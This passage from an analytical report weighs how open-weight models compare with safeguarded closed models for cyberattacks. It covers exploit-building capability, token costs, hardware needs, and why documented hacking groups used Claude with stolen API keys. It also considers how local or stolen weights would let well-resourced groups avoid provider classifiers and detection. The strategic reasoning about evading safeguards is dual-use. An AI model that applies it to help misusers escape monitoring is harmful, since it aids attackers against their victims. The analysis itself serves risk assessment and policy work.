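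By late September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was highly capable of building complete exploits by itself. In October, Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mythos Preview was announced in April, so open-weight models seem to have reached this level of skill within about half a year.

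Safeguards on closed models may affect the lag. If Zhipu's failure to copy Fable 5's cyber skills slowed its progress, then Fable's classifiers also delayed the models that people without access to Fable could download. But Zhipu then turned to other closed models, so the delay may have been short.

### What it takes to run them

Open-weight models are often much cheaper to use than closed ones. At the developers' own prices, AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But these prices are for using a model through a company's servers, where the company could inspect a misuser's traffic or close the account. Only a misuser who controls the hardware avoids this risk completely.

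Large models need a lot of memory. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, has 235 billion parameters, so even at one byte each it needs 235 gigabytes, over seven times the memory of a 32-gigabyte consumer graphics card. Running 30 agents at a useful speed takes more hardware and someone who can maintain it. A provider spreads these costs over many customers, while a private operator pays for the machines even when they are idle. Renting machines takes less money up front, but the rental company has a record of who paid.

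Smaller models can run on a single consumer graphics card, but they are further behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that such models match frontier performance within a year. If the error half-life doubles every four months, as assumed above, a full year's lag would cut it from 12 hours to 1.5. The model would then finish about 2% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 10% for the screened frontier model in the first example. A person with one graphics card might therefore do better on long tasks through an API, even if they were often stopped there.

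### Why documented attackers still use APIs

All the hacking groups in Anthropic's 2026 collection used Claude, and some stole API keys to do so. They evidently thought a hosted model was worth the risk of detection, or at least easier to get than hardware. GTG-50020's repeated attempts to reach a pre-release Claude model also suggest that some criminals would rather have the strongest models than ones without safeguards.

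But a report by Anthropic can only describe people who used Claude. A group that ran its whole campaign on its own machines would leave no requests for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to find, and its victims might have no way to tell which model it had used. Provider reports therefore can't show how common such campaigns are. Most of the period Anthropic covers was also before GLM-5.3, so some of the groups in its report might have chosen differently if they had started later.

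A misuser can combine hosted and local models, as the surveillance system in Mali shows. A consultant designed it with Claude, but it runs on local models. Anthropic could act against the difficult design work, but the routine work that followed could continue after the ban. In such cases, an open-weight model only has to be good enough for the routine work, which lasts longest, and doesn't have to match frontier models.

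Anthropic also notes that publicly available software now reproduces much of what GTG-1002's operators built to coordinate their agents. A group that wants to run its own model still needs hardware but may no longer need to write that software.

### Who would gain most?

Refusal-free weights would probably help well-resourced groups most, especially those that run long, openly offensive operations against many targets. These groups can afford the hardware, and their agents take many steps that a provider's classifiers would recognise. GTG-20006's automated rebuilding of detected malware is a good example, because the work is repetitive and may have to continue for months. A model half a year behind the frontier may be good enough for it, and a ban from the provider would leave the group with malware that defenders can detect.

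A group like this would also gain secrecy. Anthropic used GTG-20006's activity on Claude to identify more than 20 target organisations, and says it shares intelligence from such cases with authorities where appropriate. If the group had run a model on its own hardware, it would have left no such record. Secrecy could matter more to an intelligence service than a higher success rate.

Stolen frontier weights would offer the same secrecy and a much longer error half-life, but their advantage would fade. A stolen copy doesn't improve by itself, so if open-weight models trail the frontier by six months, anyone could download a similarly capable model about six months later. The theft would be most valuable to a group that already had targets and data-centre hardware ready.

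Criminals with little money or technical skill would gain less. They could use an open-weight model through a hosting company, which is cheap but lets the company cut them off, or run a small model that often fails on long tasks. This could change quickly as models that fit on consumer hardware improve.

Misusers whose requests look like ordinary work, such as the operators of the fraudulent dating apps, gain little from avoiding safeguards. A group that needs only one very difficult exploit may also prefer a frontier model, even if the provider stops most of its attempts, because a weaker model might never succeed.
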